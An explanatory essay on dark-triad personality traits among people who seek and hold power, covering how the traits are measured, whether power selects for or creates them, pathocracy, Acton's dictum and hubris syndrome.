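# Dark-triad personality traits among people who seek and win power

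## The three traits, how they are measured, and how they could collect at the top

The dark triad is three personality traits, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which go with selfish, cold or deceitful treatment of other people. Psychologists treat the traits as matters of degree, so everyone falls somewhere on each scale. Since 2002 researchers have published hundreds of studies of the three together, many about behaviour at work and some, more recently, about politicians. Researchers often ask whether people high in these traits are over-represented among executives, elected leaders and dictators, and if so, whether such people reach the top more often than others or being at the top strengthens the traits.

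Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, have also taken up the question. *What is malevolence?*, a post written for them, argues that people with worrying levels of dark traits are common enough, and likely enough to gain and hold power, to influence how the most advanced AI turns out.

### The traits

Narcissism is grandiosity, entitlement and a need for admiration. A narcissistic manager might present the team's work as his own and turn on a colleague who corrects him in a meeting. On the standard questionnaire, people high in the trait tend to agree with the statement "If I ruled the world it would be a much better place". Research on organisations nearly always concerns this grandiose form rather than vulnerable narcissism, which involves shame, helplessness and low self-esteem.

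Psychopathy combines callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and poor impulse control. Some researchers add boldness, but others dispute this. A salesman high in psychopathy might lie to close a deal, gamble away the client's money and feel nothing afterwards. One common self-report scale includes the item "I enjoy gambling for large stakes."

Machiavellianism is a cynical view of other people combined with a readiness to deceive and exploit them for gain. A sample item is "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there". As an example of typical behaviour, *The Dark Triad and Workplace Behavior* (LeBreton, Shiverdecker and Grimaldi, 2018) cites a study in which people with Machiavellian tendencies undermined their peers to look better to a supervisor, but only when resources were scarce. That condition fits the theory that Machiavellians plan, guard their reputations and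 cheat when they stand to gain, whereas psychopaths take whatever is within reach.

### Where the grouping came from

The three traits have different origins. The study of Machiavellianism as a trait began when the psychologist Richard Christie picked statements out of Machiavelli's books and found that people differed reliably in how far they agreed with them. Robert Raskin and Calvin Hall based a narcissism questionnaire for ordinary people on a psychiatric diagnosis. Robert Hare built a psychopathy questionnaire from items that separated clinically diagnosed psychopaths from everyone else. By the late 1990s some psychologists suspected that, outside clinics and prisons, all three scales measured the same thing.

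Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, tested that suspicion and named the group. They gave 245 psychology students a questionnaire for each trait and examined the correlations between the scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. At 0, a person's score on one measure is no help in guessing their score on the other, while at 1 it determines the other score exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common, so measures with a correlation of .50 share a quarter of those differences.

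The correlations among the three traits ranged from .25 to .50, so the traits overlapped but were far from identical. Paulhus and Williams then compared them with the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Only low agreeableness was associated with all three. Narcissists and psychopaths were outgoing, Machiavellians and psychopaths were careless about duties, and only psychopaths were low in anxiety. In another test, the students rated how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist. Narcissists claimed to know more of the made-up items, but Machiavellians did not.

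The main finding has held up beyond this single sample of students working for course credit, which alone would be weak evidence for a whole field. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) combined six decades of research in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* and also found that the three traits overlap but are distinct enough to treat separately.

### One dark core, or a fourth trait

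Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, attribute the overlap among dark traits to a single disposition, which they call D. It is the tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so ("they would do the same to me"). They modelled D on general intelligence, the common factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. On this account, the separate traits are forms of D. The psychopath hardly notices the harm he does, the Machiavellian notices but does not care, and the sadist enjoys it. In studies covering nine dark traits, D predicted selfish and dishonest behaviour, and adding the individual traits rarely improved the prediction.

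*Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* notes that some researchers think D, the proposed core of the dark traits, is just low agreeableness or low Honesty-Humility. Honesty-Humility is a dimension that a six-factor model of personality adds to the usual five. LeBreton and colleagues cite its correlations with narcissism (−.53), Machiavellianism (−.57) and psychopathy (−.72), which make the Honesty-Humility explanation plausible.

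A single score such as D leaves out too much for the study of power. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* (2023) argues that dark traits are arguably set apart from one another by their harmless parts, such as the impulsiveness in psychopathy. Yet these parts are the most likely to advance or end a career. A narcissist's outgoing confidence may help him in an election, and a psychopath's lack of restraint may get him fired. The separate traits may well predict better than D whether someone gains power over others, though D may well be better for predicting how he would treat them.

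The most common addition to the triad is sadism, pleasure in others' suffering, which makes it a "dark tetrad". The case for adding it is that a sadist wants others to suffer, while a callous person may only be indifferent. Some longtermist writers use "malevolence" for high levels of all four traits. *What is malevolence?* reports that in a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. But this is only one item, and a respondent thinking of a particular abuser or war criminal could agree with it without being very sadistic.

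### The instruments and what they miss

The Narcissistic Personality Inventory has 40 pairs of statements, and respondents choose the one in each pair that fits them better. It does not cover vulnerable narcissism. Researchers have found anywhere from two to seven components in it, usually including "leadership/authority". This complicates studies of leaders, because an executive who endorses statements about being in charge of others may be accurately describing the job.

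Machiavellianism is usually measured with the Mach-IV, a list of 20 statements that respondents rate for agreement. The theory treats Machiavellianism as a single trait, but the Mach-IV's items do not measure one. *A critical appraisal of the Dark Triad literature* (Miller, Vize and colleagues, 2019) raises the more serious objection that current Machiavellianism scales in general are barely distinguishable from psychopathy scales. The scales may therefore fail to capture the patient schemer the theory describes, and a finding about "Machiavellian" managers may really be about mildly psychopathic ones.

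With the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, also Hare's work, a trained assessor interviews the person, reads their court, prison or medical records, and scores 20 features from 0 to 2, for a total out of 40. The records make it harder to get a low score by charming the assessor. Some of the features concern criminal conduct, and critics object that the checklist gives it too much weight. A ruthless banker with a clean record will score lower than an equally ruthless convict. Estimates of how common psychopathy is also depend on the tool. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis of 16 adult samples that put psychopathy in the general population at 1.2% by the checklist and at 4.5% across all instruments.

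The Psychopathic Personality Inventory is a self-report questionnaire of about 180 items on eight scales, including coldheartedness, fearlessness, social potency and stress immunity. It does not require case files or criminal convictions, so it suits people who have never been in prison. The total score is hard to interpret because two people can reach the same total, one through coldness and impulsiveness and the other largely through charm and steady nerves.

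Researchers who want to measure all three traits in one short survey use the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items, or the Dirty Dozen, which has 12. In a comparison that LeBreton and colleagues report, the Short Dark Triad correlated at .68 to .78 with the long questionnaires, and the Dirty Dozen at only .46 to .56. More recent work has also found problems with the Short Dark Triad. Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the dark triad*, pooled studies from the United States and Canada and concluded that its items need revising. *Unveiling the Dark* found that it separates the three traits poorly and that the two scales agree least on narcissism. Two surveys that report on "narcissism" may therefore be measuring somewhat different things.

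All the self-report scales ask people who may be practised liars to describe themselves honestly. This weakness matters most at the top, because a candidate for chief executive has far more reason to fake the answers than an anonymous student does. LeBreton and colleagues cite a study in which all three traits predicted deceptive self-presentation in job interviews, and *What is malevolence?* acknowledges that no existing measure is immune to manipulation. Politicians also seldom take such tests. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found that 80% of 40 studies of politicians relied wholly or partly on ratings by experts or other observers, and only 17.5% involved politicians directly.

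### A high score is not a diagnosis

A personality disorder involves much the same behaviour as a high questionnaire score, but to a greater degree and in more areas of the person's life. LeBreton and colleagues describe the clinical case as someone who fails as an employee, spouse, parent and friend. A person with a high score often gets by well enough. A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, plus distress or impairment. The nearest diagnosis to psychopathy is antisocial personality disorder, and Machiavellianism has no corresponding diagnosis.

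The threshold for diagnosing a personality disorder is partly a matter of convention, and moving it changes the count a great deal. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% met the definition of narcissistic personality disorder when only one of their symptoms had to cause trouble in their social life or work. When other researchers required every counted symptom to cause distress or impairment, the rate in the same survey fell to 1.0%. A grandiose, entitled person whose career is flourishing may escape the diagnosis because the traits have done him no harm, so the number of presidents or executives with a disorder is a poor measure of how dark their personalities are.

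### Reading the numbers

Studies that compare groups usually give the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 2% lie more than two above it. A modest gap between averages can mean a large gap at the extreme. If executives averaged half a standard deviation higher than the public on some trait, most executives would still be unremarkable, but nearly 7% of them would score more than two standard deviations above the public's average, compared with about 2% of the public.

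Steep competition has a similar effect on weak correlations. If a trait correlated at just .10 with how far people rise, and the pattern held all the way up, the top one in a thousand people would average about a third of a standard deviation above the mean on that trait. Studies of students or middle managers cannot show whether the pattern holds that far up.

In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many studies, usually giving larger ones more weight, and look for reasons why the results differ. O'Boyle and colleagues combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people. The average correlation with job performance was −.08 for psychopathy, −.06 for Machiavellianism and −.02 for narcissism, so each trait accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance. Pooling reduces chance errors but can't correct a flaw that all the studies share, and Miller and colleagues argue that dark-triad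 researchers rely too much on easily recruited participants and on a single method of measurement.

### Becoming a leader and leading well

Success as a leader can mean two things, and a trait may help with one and hurt the other. Leadership emergence is being seen as a leader or being given a leading position. Researchers often study it by having strangers work on a task together and then asking them who led. Leadership effectiveness is how well the group then performs, or how well others rate the leader's work. Confident talk, for example, could help someone get chosen as leader early on but do nothing for the group's later performance.

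Effectiveness ratings also depend on who gives them. A boss who sees polished presentations and a subordinate who gets shouted at judge the same person on different evidence. A boss's rating may partly measure how well someone manages upwards, a skill that people high in these traits are supposed to have.

### Six ways the powerful could come to look darker

If a careful survey found that people in power score well above the public on dark traits, at least six processes could explain the result, alone or together. People high in these traits may want power more and so make up a larger share of the candidates. They may be better at winning it, through charm, ruthlessness or a taste for risk. Or they may win no more often than others but keep power longer. These three are forms of selection, which can also work against such people if voters or boards recognize and reject them.

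Holding office could also make decent people callous. Or it could leave character unchanged but remove the constraints that had kept a cruel person from acting cruelly. Finally, there may be no real difference to explain, only the appearance of one, because historians and journalists write more about cruel leaders than about dull, competent ministers. *What is malevolence?* treats the number of apparently sadistic dictators in history as some evidence that sadists rise to power. That number is evidence that they sometimes do, but we can't tell how often without a count of all the other rulers.

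| Process | Before taking power | After taking power |
|---|---|---|
| More of them seek power | Candidates already score above the public | Each person's traits stay the same |
| More of them win it | Winners already score above the rivals they beat | Each person's traits stay the same |
| More of them keep it | Newcomers need not stand out | Each person's traits stay the same, but the average rises with time in office as milder people leave |
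| Office changes them | Future office-holders score like comparable people | The same person's scores rise |
| Office exposes what was already there | Some score high, though they may behave well | Scores stay the same; conduct worsens, mostly among those who scored high before |
| Observers notice the worst cases | No difference from comparable people | No difference in a complete sample; only the famous cases look dark |

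Several of these explanations are easy to mistake for one another. If rulers with darker traits last longer in office, veterans will show darker traits than newcomers even though nobody has changed, and a researcher who compares the two groups once could wrongly conclude that power corrupts. A researcher who tracks only conduct could make the same mistake, since behaviour gets worse both when office changes a person and when it merely removes restraints. To separate the explanations, researchers need to measure the same people before and after an election, including the candidates who lost. Even then, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory could mislead, because a newly promoted person can truthfully agree with more of its statements about authority than before.

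## The view that power attracts and rewards dark personalities

Many psychologists and political writers believe that people high in dark traits are over-represented in high office because they want power more than others do and are better at getting and keeping it. They can also accept that office changes people, as Brian Klaas, a political scientist at University College London, does in McKinsey's *Author Talks*. But they think a cruel president or chief executive was usually much the same person before taking office.

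Robert Hare, who developed the Psychopathy Checklist, is probably the best-known proponent of this view. In BCBusiness' *How UBC behavioural scientist Robert Hare is keeping psychopaths out* (2016), he says that most psychopaths are not convicted criminals and calls psychopathy a "predatory life strategy" that can succeed in business, politics, academia and entertainment. He describes the typical corporate psychopath as well brought up, good-looking, articulate and well connected. Someone with those advantages could expect a good career anyway, so the description doesn't show how much psychopathy contributes.

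Hare's collaborator Paul Babiak, an organisational psychologist, came across a case that fits the view well. A high-tech firm had hired him to settle a conflict inside a team. Senior managers loved the team's leader, "Dave", and some of the staff worshipped him, but a splinter group thought he was a liar who blamed others for his own failures. Then the firm abruptly disbanded the team, promoted Dave and sidelined his boss. Babiak scored Dave one point above the checklist's threshold for psychopathy.

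### From wanting power to keeping it

Klaas describes three hurdles in *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, an essay in his newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths. A person must seek power, obtain it and then maintain it. Obtaining it involves both beating rivals and winning over whoever makes the choice. A trait could help with one and not the other, so it makes sense to separate them, which gives four stages: wanting power, competing for it, being chosen and keeping it.

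When Klaas asks lecture audiences who would swap careers with a member of Congress or Parliament, few people raise their hands. He explains their reluctance with a formula that the political scientist G. S. Black proposed in 1972, u = PB − C. Here P is the chance of winning, B the benefit of winning and C the cost of running, and a person runs if the result is positive. Suppose the benefit is 50 units and the cost is 10. Someone who puts her chances at 10% gets 5 − 10 = −5 and does not run. A narcissist with the same real chances who puts them at 30% gets 15 − 10 = 5 and runs. Dark traits could also raise B, because a person who craves status gets more out of winning, and lower C, because a person who feels little shame is less bothered by the pandering and the public attacks.

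Hare expects psychopaths to go wherever there is power, prestige or money, because predators look for "feeding grounds". Steve Taylor, a psychologist at Leeds Beckett University, adds in The Conversation that empathic people have little desire for dominance and prefer to stay "on the ground", which leaves positions of power open to others. He offers no data for this claim and overlooks people who run for office out of a sense of duty.

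On this view, a lack of scruples helps people compete for power, because someone willing to lie, take credit for others' work or betray an ally has more options than an honest rival. Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, says in UBC Alumni Magazine's *The “strongmen” who are breaking democracies* that people with dark traits tend to see dealings with others as dog-eat-dog and rarely look for an outcome that suits both sides.

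How much a lack of scruples helps people win power depends on the rules they work under. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1944 that under a regime that needs cruel things done, "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Stewartson (2026), in *The Downside-Up*, applies this passage to present-day America. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) similarly argues that where politics is unstable and the rule of law is absent, people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage. Babiak sees a milder version of this in companies going through mergers and layoffs, because he says the psychopath "thrives on" rapid change (The Week, *Is your boss a psychopath?*). But where courts, auditors and journalists do their jobs, acting without scruples may end a career.

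A charming first impression is supposed to help people get hired and promoted. Klaas points out that organisations choose people largely on short performances, and an interview panel that sees a candidate for an hour is unlikely to find out how he treats his subordinates. When Babiak tested about 200 employees American companies had selected for management training, bosses rated the high scorers on the checklist well for charisma, strategic thinking and communication, but marked them down for responsibility, performance and teamwork. Hare warns in NZ Herald's *Hare's test* that these professionals were not a random sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if polish impresses people more than results do.

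Voters may want some of these traits. Ten Brinke says that economic uncertainty or military conflict can raise support for a dominant leader, because frightened people may mistake ruthlessness for strength. Others may not notice them. Althaus and Baumann describe dictators who posed as selfless visionaries, and quote Harry Truman's impression that Stalin "would stand by his agreements", though they add that politicians may say such things only to keep an alliance together.

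To keep power, a leader has to deal with rivals, and a leader who feels no loyalty to them can remove them early. This may mean having them transferred in a company or shot in a dictatorship. The evidence is thinnest for this part of the argument, about keeping power. *What is malevolence?* sets out a similar sequence of motivation, ability and retention, and acknowledges that few studies address retention directly. It also notes that narcissists can fall out of favour once people see through them.

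Small advantages multiply along a chain like this. If people in the top 2.3% on some dark trait were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to get past each of the four links, they would be about five times as likely to get past all four (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5) and would make up about a tenth of the people in power. But a disadvantage at one link can cancel the advantages at the others. If the same people were only 0.3 times as likely as others to keep power, they would be no more common at the top than anywhere else (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.3 ≈ 1).

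### Pathocracy

Andrzej Łobaczewski, a Polish psychologist who lived under Nazi occupation and then communist rule, went further and claimed that such people can take over whole governments. He called the result "pathocracy", a system in which "a small pathological minority takes control over a society of normal people". Taylor (2021) gives the fullest sympathetic account of the idea in *The problem of pathocracy*.

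The process starts when a disordered person emerges as a leader. Some of the ruling class are appalled, but others mistake his impulsiveness for decisiveness and his narcissism for confidence. People with similar traits see an opportunity and attach themselves to him. Conscientious officials resign or the leader throws them out, until hardly any are left in the government. Propaganda about enemies and a glorious future then draws ordinary people into cruelty as well. Łobaczewski thought that pathocracies always fail in the end because most of the population still has empathy and morals.

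If a dark leader hires people like himself and drives the others away, a government could end up with many more dark personalities than elections alone would bring in. Taylor sees this in Donald Trump's first administration, where loyalists replaced officials who had thought of themselves as "the adults in the room". The writer Ramon Glazov, in Overland's *(((Bearded schizoidal fanatics)))*, replies that Trump also fell out with Steve Bannon and John Bolton, and that commentators have looked for a lasting pattern in his hiring and firing without finding one. A narcissist might also prefer insecure, dependent followers to other narcissists, who could become rivals.

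Łobaczewski's own evidence is close to worthless because nobody can check it. Glazov reports that Łobaczewski claimed to be the last survivor of a secret research network, said that the original papers had been destroyed and rewrote the book from memory. Łobaczewski puts the disordered minority at 6% of the population, a tenth of them psychopaths, and holds that after several years of pathocracy every psychopath in the country takes part in it. That would require a great deal of trust, cooperation and long-term planning, which clinicians know psychopaths for lacking. He also believed that psychopathy is inherited through a single gene, treated the forged *Protocols of the Learned Elders of Zion* as genuine and wanted a eugenic programme to breed personality disorders out of the population.

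Taylor keeps the outline of this account but drops most of the detail. He places people on a spectrum from great empathy to great ruthlessness, and he thinks competitive, unequal societies encourage dark traits. His version is more believable but predicts less, since a government of somewhat ruthless people is hard to tell apart from an ordinary one. Researchers could still test the claim about followers by tracking who leaves and who joins when a leader with dark traits takes over.

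### Often, or more often than other people?

Althaus and Baumann write that malevolent people "often" rise to power, and list a dozen or so likely examples, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. They say more cautiously that people with raised levels of the traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because many of them are obsessed with power and fame, and perhaps because the traits help them rise.

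Althaus and Baumann may only need to show that people with dark traits sometimes reach the top, because a single ruler of that kind can do enormous harm. Showing that such people are over-represented among rulers is harder, because it also requires counting the rulers who lack these traits. Althaus and Baumann name Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as leaders who rose within fairly autocratic systems and seemed much more benevolent. They also concede that the worst rulers attract the closest scrutiny, and Glazov complains that we look for narcissism in leaders like Hitler but not in leaders like Churchill.

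Althaus and Baumann suggest in a footnote that if a country filled its offices by lottery, or let the eldest child inherit the throne, its rulers would be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Fierce competition might produce malevolent rulers more often than this baseline, and a good selection procedure might produce them less often. The lottery is the better baseline if dark traits are partly genetic, as Althaus and Baumann hold, because the descendants of a ruthless founder would not be quite a random sample of the population.

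### How a weak link matters at the extreme

The advantage at each link need not be large. Researchers have reported a correlation of about .16 between narcissism and becoming a leader. If a trait were correlated that weakly with how far people rise, it would account for less than 3% of the differences between them, and nobody in an office would notice the effect.

If how far people rise follows a bell curve, the top one in 1,000 average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.16 puts their average on the trait 0.54 standard deviations above everyone else's. Their whole distribution on the trait shifts up by about that much, so the share who score more than two standard deviations above the public's average rises from 2.3% in the public to about 7% in this group. The top one in a million average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in how far they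 rise, instead of 3.37.

| Correlation with rising | Share of people selected | Average on the trait, in standard deviations | More than two standard deviations above the public's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 2.3% |
| .05 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 3.3% |
| .05 | 1 in a million | 0.25 | 4.0% |
| .16 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.54 | 7% |
| .16 | 1 in a million | 0.79 | 11% |

The strength of the link matters more than how exclusive the office is. Making the selection a thousand times stricter raises the group's average by only about half, whereas tripling the correlation triples it. Overrepresentation also increases with more extreme scores. About 0.13% of the public score more than three standard deviations above average, but with a correlation of .16, about 1.3% of the top one in a million would, nearly ten times the share.

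The same arithmetic casts doubt on the largest estimates. Klaas reports that studies have found psychopaths to be between four and a hundred times as common in leadership positions as in the general population, with some of the best studies finding a ratio close to twenty-five. If one person in a hundred counts as a psychopath, a correlation of .16 would make psychopaths about three and a half times as common among the top one in 1,000 as in the general population, and about six times as common among the top one in a million. For them to be twenty-five times as common among the top one in 1,000, the correlation would have to be about .5. Most leadership positions are much less exclusive than that, so the same ratio would require an even stronger correlation.

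All of this assumes, above all, that a correlation found in small groups holds for the highest offices. Strangers who choose a leader after an hour have seen little more than confidence, while a prime minister has spent decades among colleagues, rivals and reporters who had time to learn what he is like. His traits may have helped him less over time, or more if the system rewards betrayal. The calculation also assumes that the bell curves hold even for one-in-a-million cases and that the relationship is the same at every level of the trait. If some narcissism helps but a lot hurts, the figures will be most wrong for the extreme personalities that people worry about.

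A correlation between narcissism and power means more narcissists at the top, even if narcissism isn't what gets them there. If they rise only because they are outgoing, voters and boards are rewarding outgoingness. A figure for narcissism also can't be assumed to apply to psychopathy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Office Jerks Get Ahead* describes a study in which narcissism went with higher salaries and Machiavellianism with leadership positions, while psychopathy went with less successful careers. With a correlation of −.16, the share of the top one in 1,000 who score more than two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would fall to about 0.5%.

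### What would count against the view

The view rests on a series of linked claims that researchers can test separately. It would be doubtful if candidates scored no higher on dark traits than similar people who never run, or if winners scored no higher than the rivals they beat. It would be much weaker if dark leaders lost power sooner than others, or if the correlation between dark traits and rank shrank towards zero as researchers moved from studying student groups to studying boardrooms and cabinets. If rulers who inherited power or were chosen by lot were as dark as those who competed for it, competition would be unlikely to explain their traits.

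Some findings seem to count against this view. Ten Brinke's own research found that hedge fund managers with psychopathic tendencies were poor investors and that senators with dark traits were often less able to find co-sponsors for their bills. Klaas replies that psychopaths are better at getting power than at using it. That is a fair answer if the people who decide on promotions ignore results, but where bosses or voters consider results, incompetence should hold such people back.

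Richard Hammersley, a health psychologist, objected in a reply to Taylor in The Psychologist that ordinary people have committed some of the worst atrocities while sure that morality, history and God were on their side. If he is right, researchers cannot infer from a regime's crimes that its leaders have dark personalities.

People who hold this view also have two replies that can make it impossible to refute. One is that disciplined psychopaths succeed while undisciplined ones end up in prison. The other is that the most dangerous people hide their traits. Both may be true, but no career or test result could count against them if researchers judge discipline only after seeing how someone's career went, or treat a low score as a sign of concealment. To test the first reply, researchers would have to measure discipline early, predict who will rise, and then check whether they do. In *Corporate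 Psychopathy* (2010), Babiak, Craig Neumann and Hare admit that researchers knew relatively little about how psychopathic features relate to corporate status, seventeen years after Hare first warned the public about psychopaths outside prison.

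## The view that holding power changes people

A president who treats people callously may have been no more callous than his neighbours when he took office. On this view, holding power made him callous and would have had much the same effect on most people, even rulers picked by lottery.

### Acton's letter

Lord Acton, an English historian and a Catholic, wrote the most famous statement of this view while arguing about how to judge medieval popes. He had criticized Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy in a review for a journal that Creighton himself edited. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton printed the review but privately objected to the charge of whitewashing.

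Acton answered Creighton on 5 April 1887, in the letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. He wrote that Creighton had called the later medieval papacy tolerant and enlightened, even though the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. He objected even more to what he took to be Creighton's principle that historians should presume popes and kings innocent. Acton thought historians should presume against the powerful, and more strongly the greater their power, because "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

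So the sentence is partly a rule for historians. The law seldom reaches kings, so Acton wanted historians to hold them responsible. His examples are crimes by people who already ruled. Elizabeth I, for instance, was said to have asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, but Acton doesn't try to show that Elizabeth was a better person before she became queen. He also writes that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence but no authority, and that authority makes them worse. Acton apparently believed that bad people rise to power and that office corrupts them further, though people usually quote him only on corruption.

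Creighton replied that the popes were men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institution they represented. He thought that doing wrong for an institution was still wrong, but not quite the same as doing wrong for oneself. A pope who signs what popes routinely sign need not be cruel, and another man in his place might well have signed too. The historian Herbert Butterfield later pointed out that Acton's thesis could be used to excuse a ruler as easily as to condemn him, because if power would corrupt almost anyone, a corrupt king is partly a victim of his position.

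### How power could make someone worse

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the most influential explanation of how power changes people. They define power as the capacity to affect other people by giving or withholding resources, or by punishing them. Their approach-inhibition theory holds that people have one motivational system that drives them towards rewards and another that makes them stop and look out for danger. According to the theory, a powerful person has more rewards within reach and fewer people who can punish him, so the approach system takes over. He feels good, notices opportunities, judges quickly and acts on impulse. He also attends less to other people, because he depends on them less than they depend on him, and he starts to see them as means to his own ends. For example, a minister might interrupt an aide because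 doing so has no bad consequences for him, and fail to notice that the aide is upset.

*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 813 samples and found the theory well supported, with most of power's indirect effect on behaviour occurring through feelings. But the impulses that powerful people act on can be kind as well as cruel. Keltner and his co-authors also expected powerful people to behave more consistently with their own traits, so a generous person might become more openly generous. They expected power to have less effect on people who must answer to someone or fear losing their position. An impulsive, inattentive leader also resembles a psychopath more than a patient Machiavellian, so if the theory is right, power may even make people worse at scheming.

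David Kipnis, an American psychologist inspired by Acton, had offered a different account in the 1970s. He argued that someone with power over others uses orders, bonuses and threats because he can, and when people do what he wants, he concludes that he made them do it. A foreman who constantly threatens his crew, for example, may never find out that they would work hard without threats. The person in power gives others little credit for good work, thinks less of them and keeps his distance, while his opinion of himself rises.

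Kipnis attributed power's corrupting effect to the powerful person's belief that he is in control. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, argue that power over other people and control over one's own life have opposite effects. Once they separated the two statistically in their surveys, power over others was associated with more aggression and exploitation, and personal control with less. The surveys can't show that power came first, because people who already exploit others may gain more power over them. If the distinction is right, a prison guard with little freedom and fifty prisoners should be at greater risk of corruption than a novelist with complete freedom and no staff.

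Flattery could change a leader more slowly. Subordinates who want promotion praise him and keep bad news from him, so he hears less and less that might correct his view of himself. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation drive of 1958–1962, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the resulting famine killed between 15 and 55 million people. A leader with such false beliefs can do enormous harm even if his character stays the same. But grandiosity is partly a belief about oneself, so years of praise could plausibly make someone more narcissistic. Flattery could also make a leader suspicious of everyone. London Business School describes powerful people becoming cynical about their colleagues' motives, which is understandable when anyone being kind might want a favour.

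The end of accountability may matter most for autocrats. An ordinary employee who humiliates colleagues risks losing his job, and a prime minister who does it risks a party revolt, but a dictator who controls the courts and the police risks much less. *Notes on the psychology of power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an evolutionary version of this idea. If exploiting others benefits people more than cooperating once they are powerful enough, evolution may have equipped them to switch to exploitation at that point. This disposition would then be common, but most people would never discover that they had it.

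These mechanisms don't require people to start out worse than anyone else, and Keltner thinks leaders often start out better. He says on Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power* that in schools, summer camps and organisations, emotionally intelligent people who focus on others rise in power. According to Fair Observer, his "power paradox" is that people gain power through empathy and giving, then turn rude and greedy once they feel powerful. Other researchers have doubted that power corrupts. Cislak and colleagues mention Rogow and Lasswell, who suggested in 1963 that it neither corrupts nor ennobles, and Cartwright and Zander, who suggested in 1968 that it leads to empathy.

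### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist who was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described what they saw as an extreme result of holding power. In a 2009 article in the journal *Brain* they proposed "hubris syndrome", with 14 symptoms. Nine of these overlap with narcissistic, antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, lists the five that Owen and Davidson considered unique to the syndrome:

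- identifying with the nation or organisation so completely that its interests and his own seem identical
- speaking of himself in the third person or as a royal "we"
- an unshakable belief that a court will vindicate him, the court in question being history or God
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- letting a "broad vision" of what is morally right replace any thought of practicality, cost or outcome

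To meet the criteria, a leader must show at least three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one of these five. Owen and Davidson call the syndrome acquired because it appears only after someone has held substantial power for a while, whereas personality disorders begin by early adulthood. Owen told The Psychologist that the syndrome occurs only in people without mental illness whose personalities could previously have passed for normal.

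Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had developed hubris syndrome. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen says that everyone involved with Thatcher and Blair describes a change of personality after several years in power. He links Blair's change to the Kosovo war, when television showed cheering troops surrounding him.

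Their study had no comparison group of similar people who never held high office. Some losing candidates may also become more stubborn and self-important as they age, but nobody writes about it. Colleagues who watched a leader fall may overestimate how humble the leader was in the early years. Some of the symptoms, such as confusing one's own interests with the nation's, are nearly impossible to show without holding office. The definition also excludes anyone who behaved this way before taking power, so no diagnosed case could show that the syndrome was there from the start.

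Selten thinks psychiatrists should consider adopting the diagnosis, but he acknowledges large gaps in the evidence. Affected leaders are very unlikely to let anyone examine them, so researchers can't check in the usual way whether experts agree on who has the syndrome. It is also hard to distinguish from narcissistic personality disorder, and he knows of no study that has systematically followed its course. He argues that most of these leaders probably functioned well beforehand, because exaggerated pride and contempt for others make it hard to win elections. Anyone who believes that dark traits help people win will reject that reasoning. He suggests following successful young politicians and business people over time, which would provide better evidence, especially if researchers also followed similar people whose careers stalled.

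Under his own definition, the leader need not have been normal before taking office. The diagnosis requires grandiosity together with irresponsibility, impulsivity, recklessness or a lack of planning, but these traits may either emerge in office or already be present and increase markedly there. Someone who already has a personality disorder can also receive the diagnosis.

### "Power always reveals"

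About 1,900 years ago, in his life of the Roman dictator Sulla (translated on Perseids), Plutarch asked whether power had changed Sulla's nature or revealed an "underlying baseness". In his account, Sulla's rival Marius was harsh from the start, and power made him harsher. But Sulla had been merry in his youth, easily moved to tears of pity, and moderate when he first succeeded, and he later had large numbers of his opponents killed. Plutarch left the question for another treatise.

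Robert Caro, who has spent decades writing a biography of President Lyndon Johnson, believed Acton when he began but no longer thinks that power always corrupts. Kelly quotes him in *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* as saying that it can even "cleanse". Caro thinks instead that "power always reveals", because someone with enough power can finally do what he always wanted to do.

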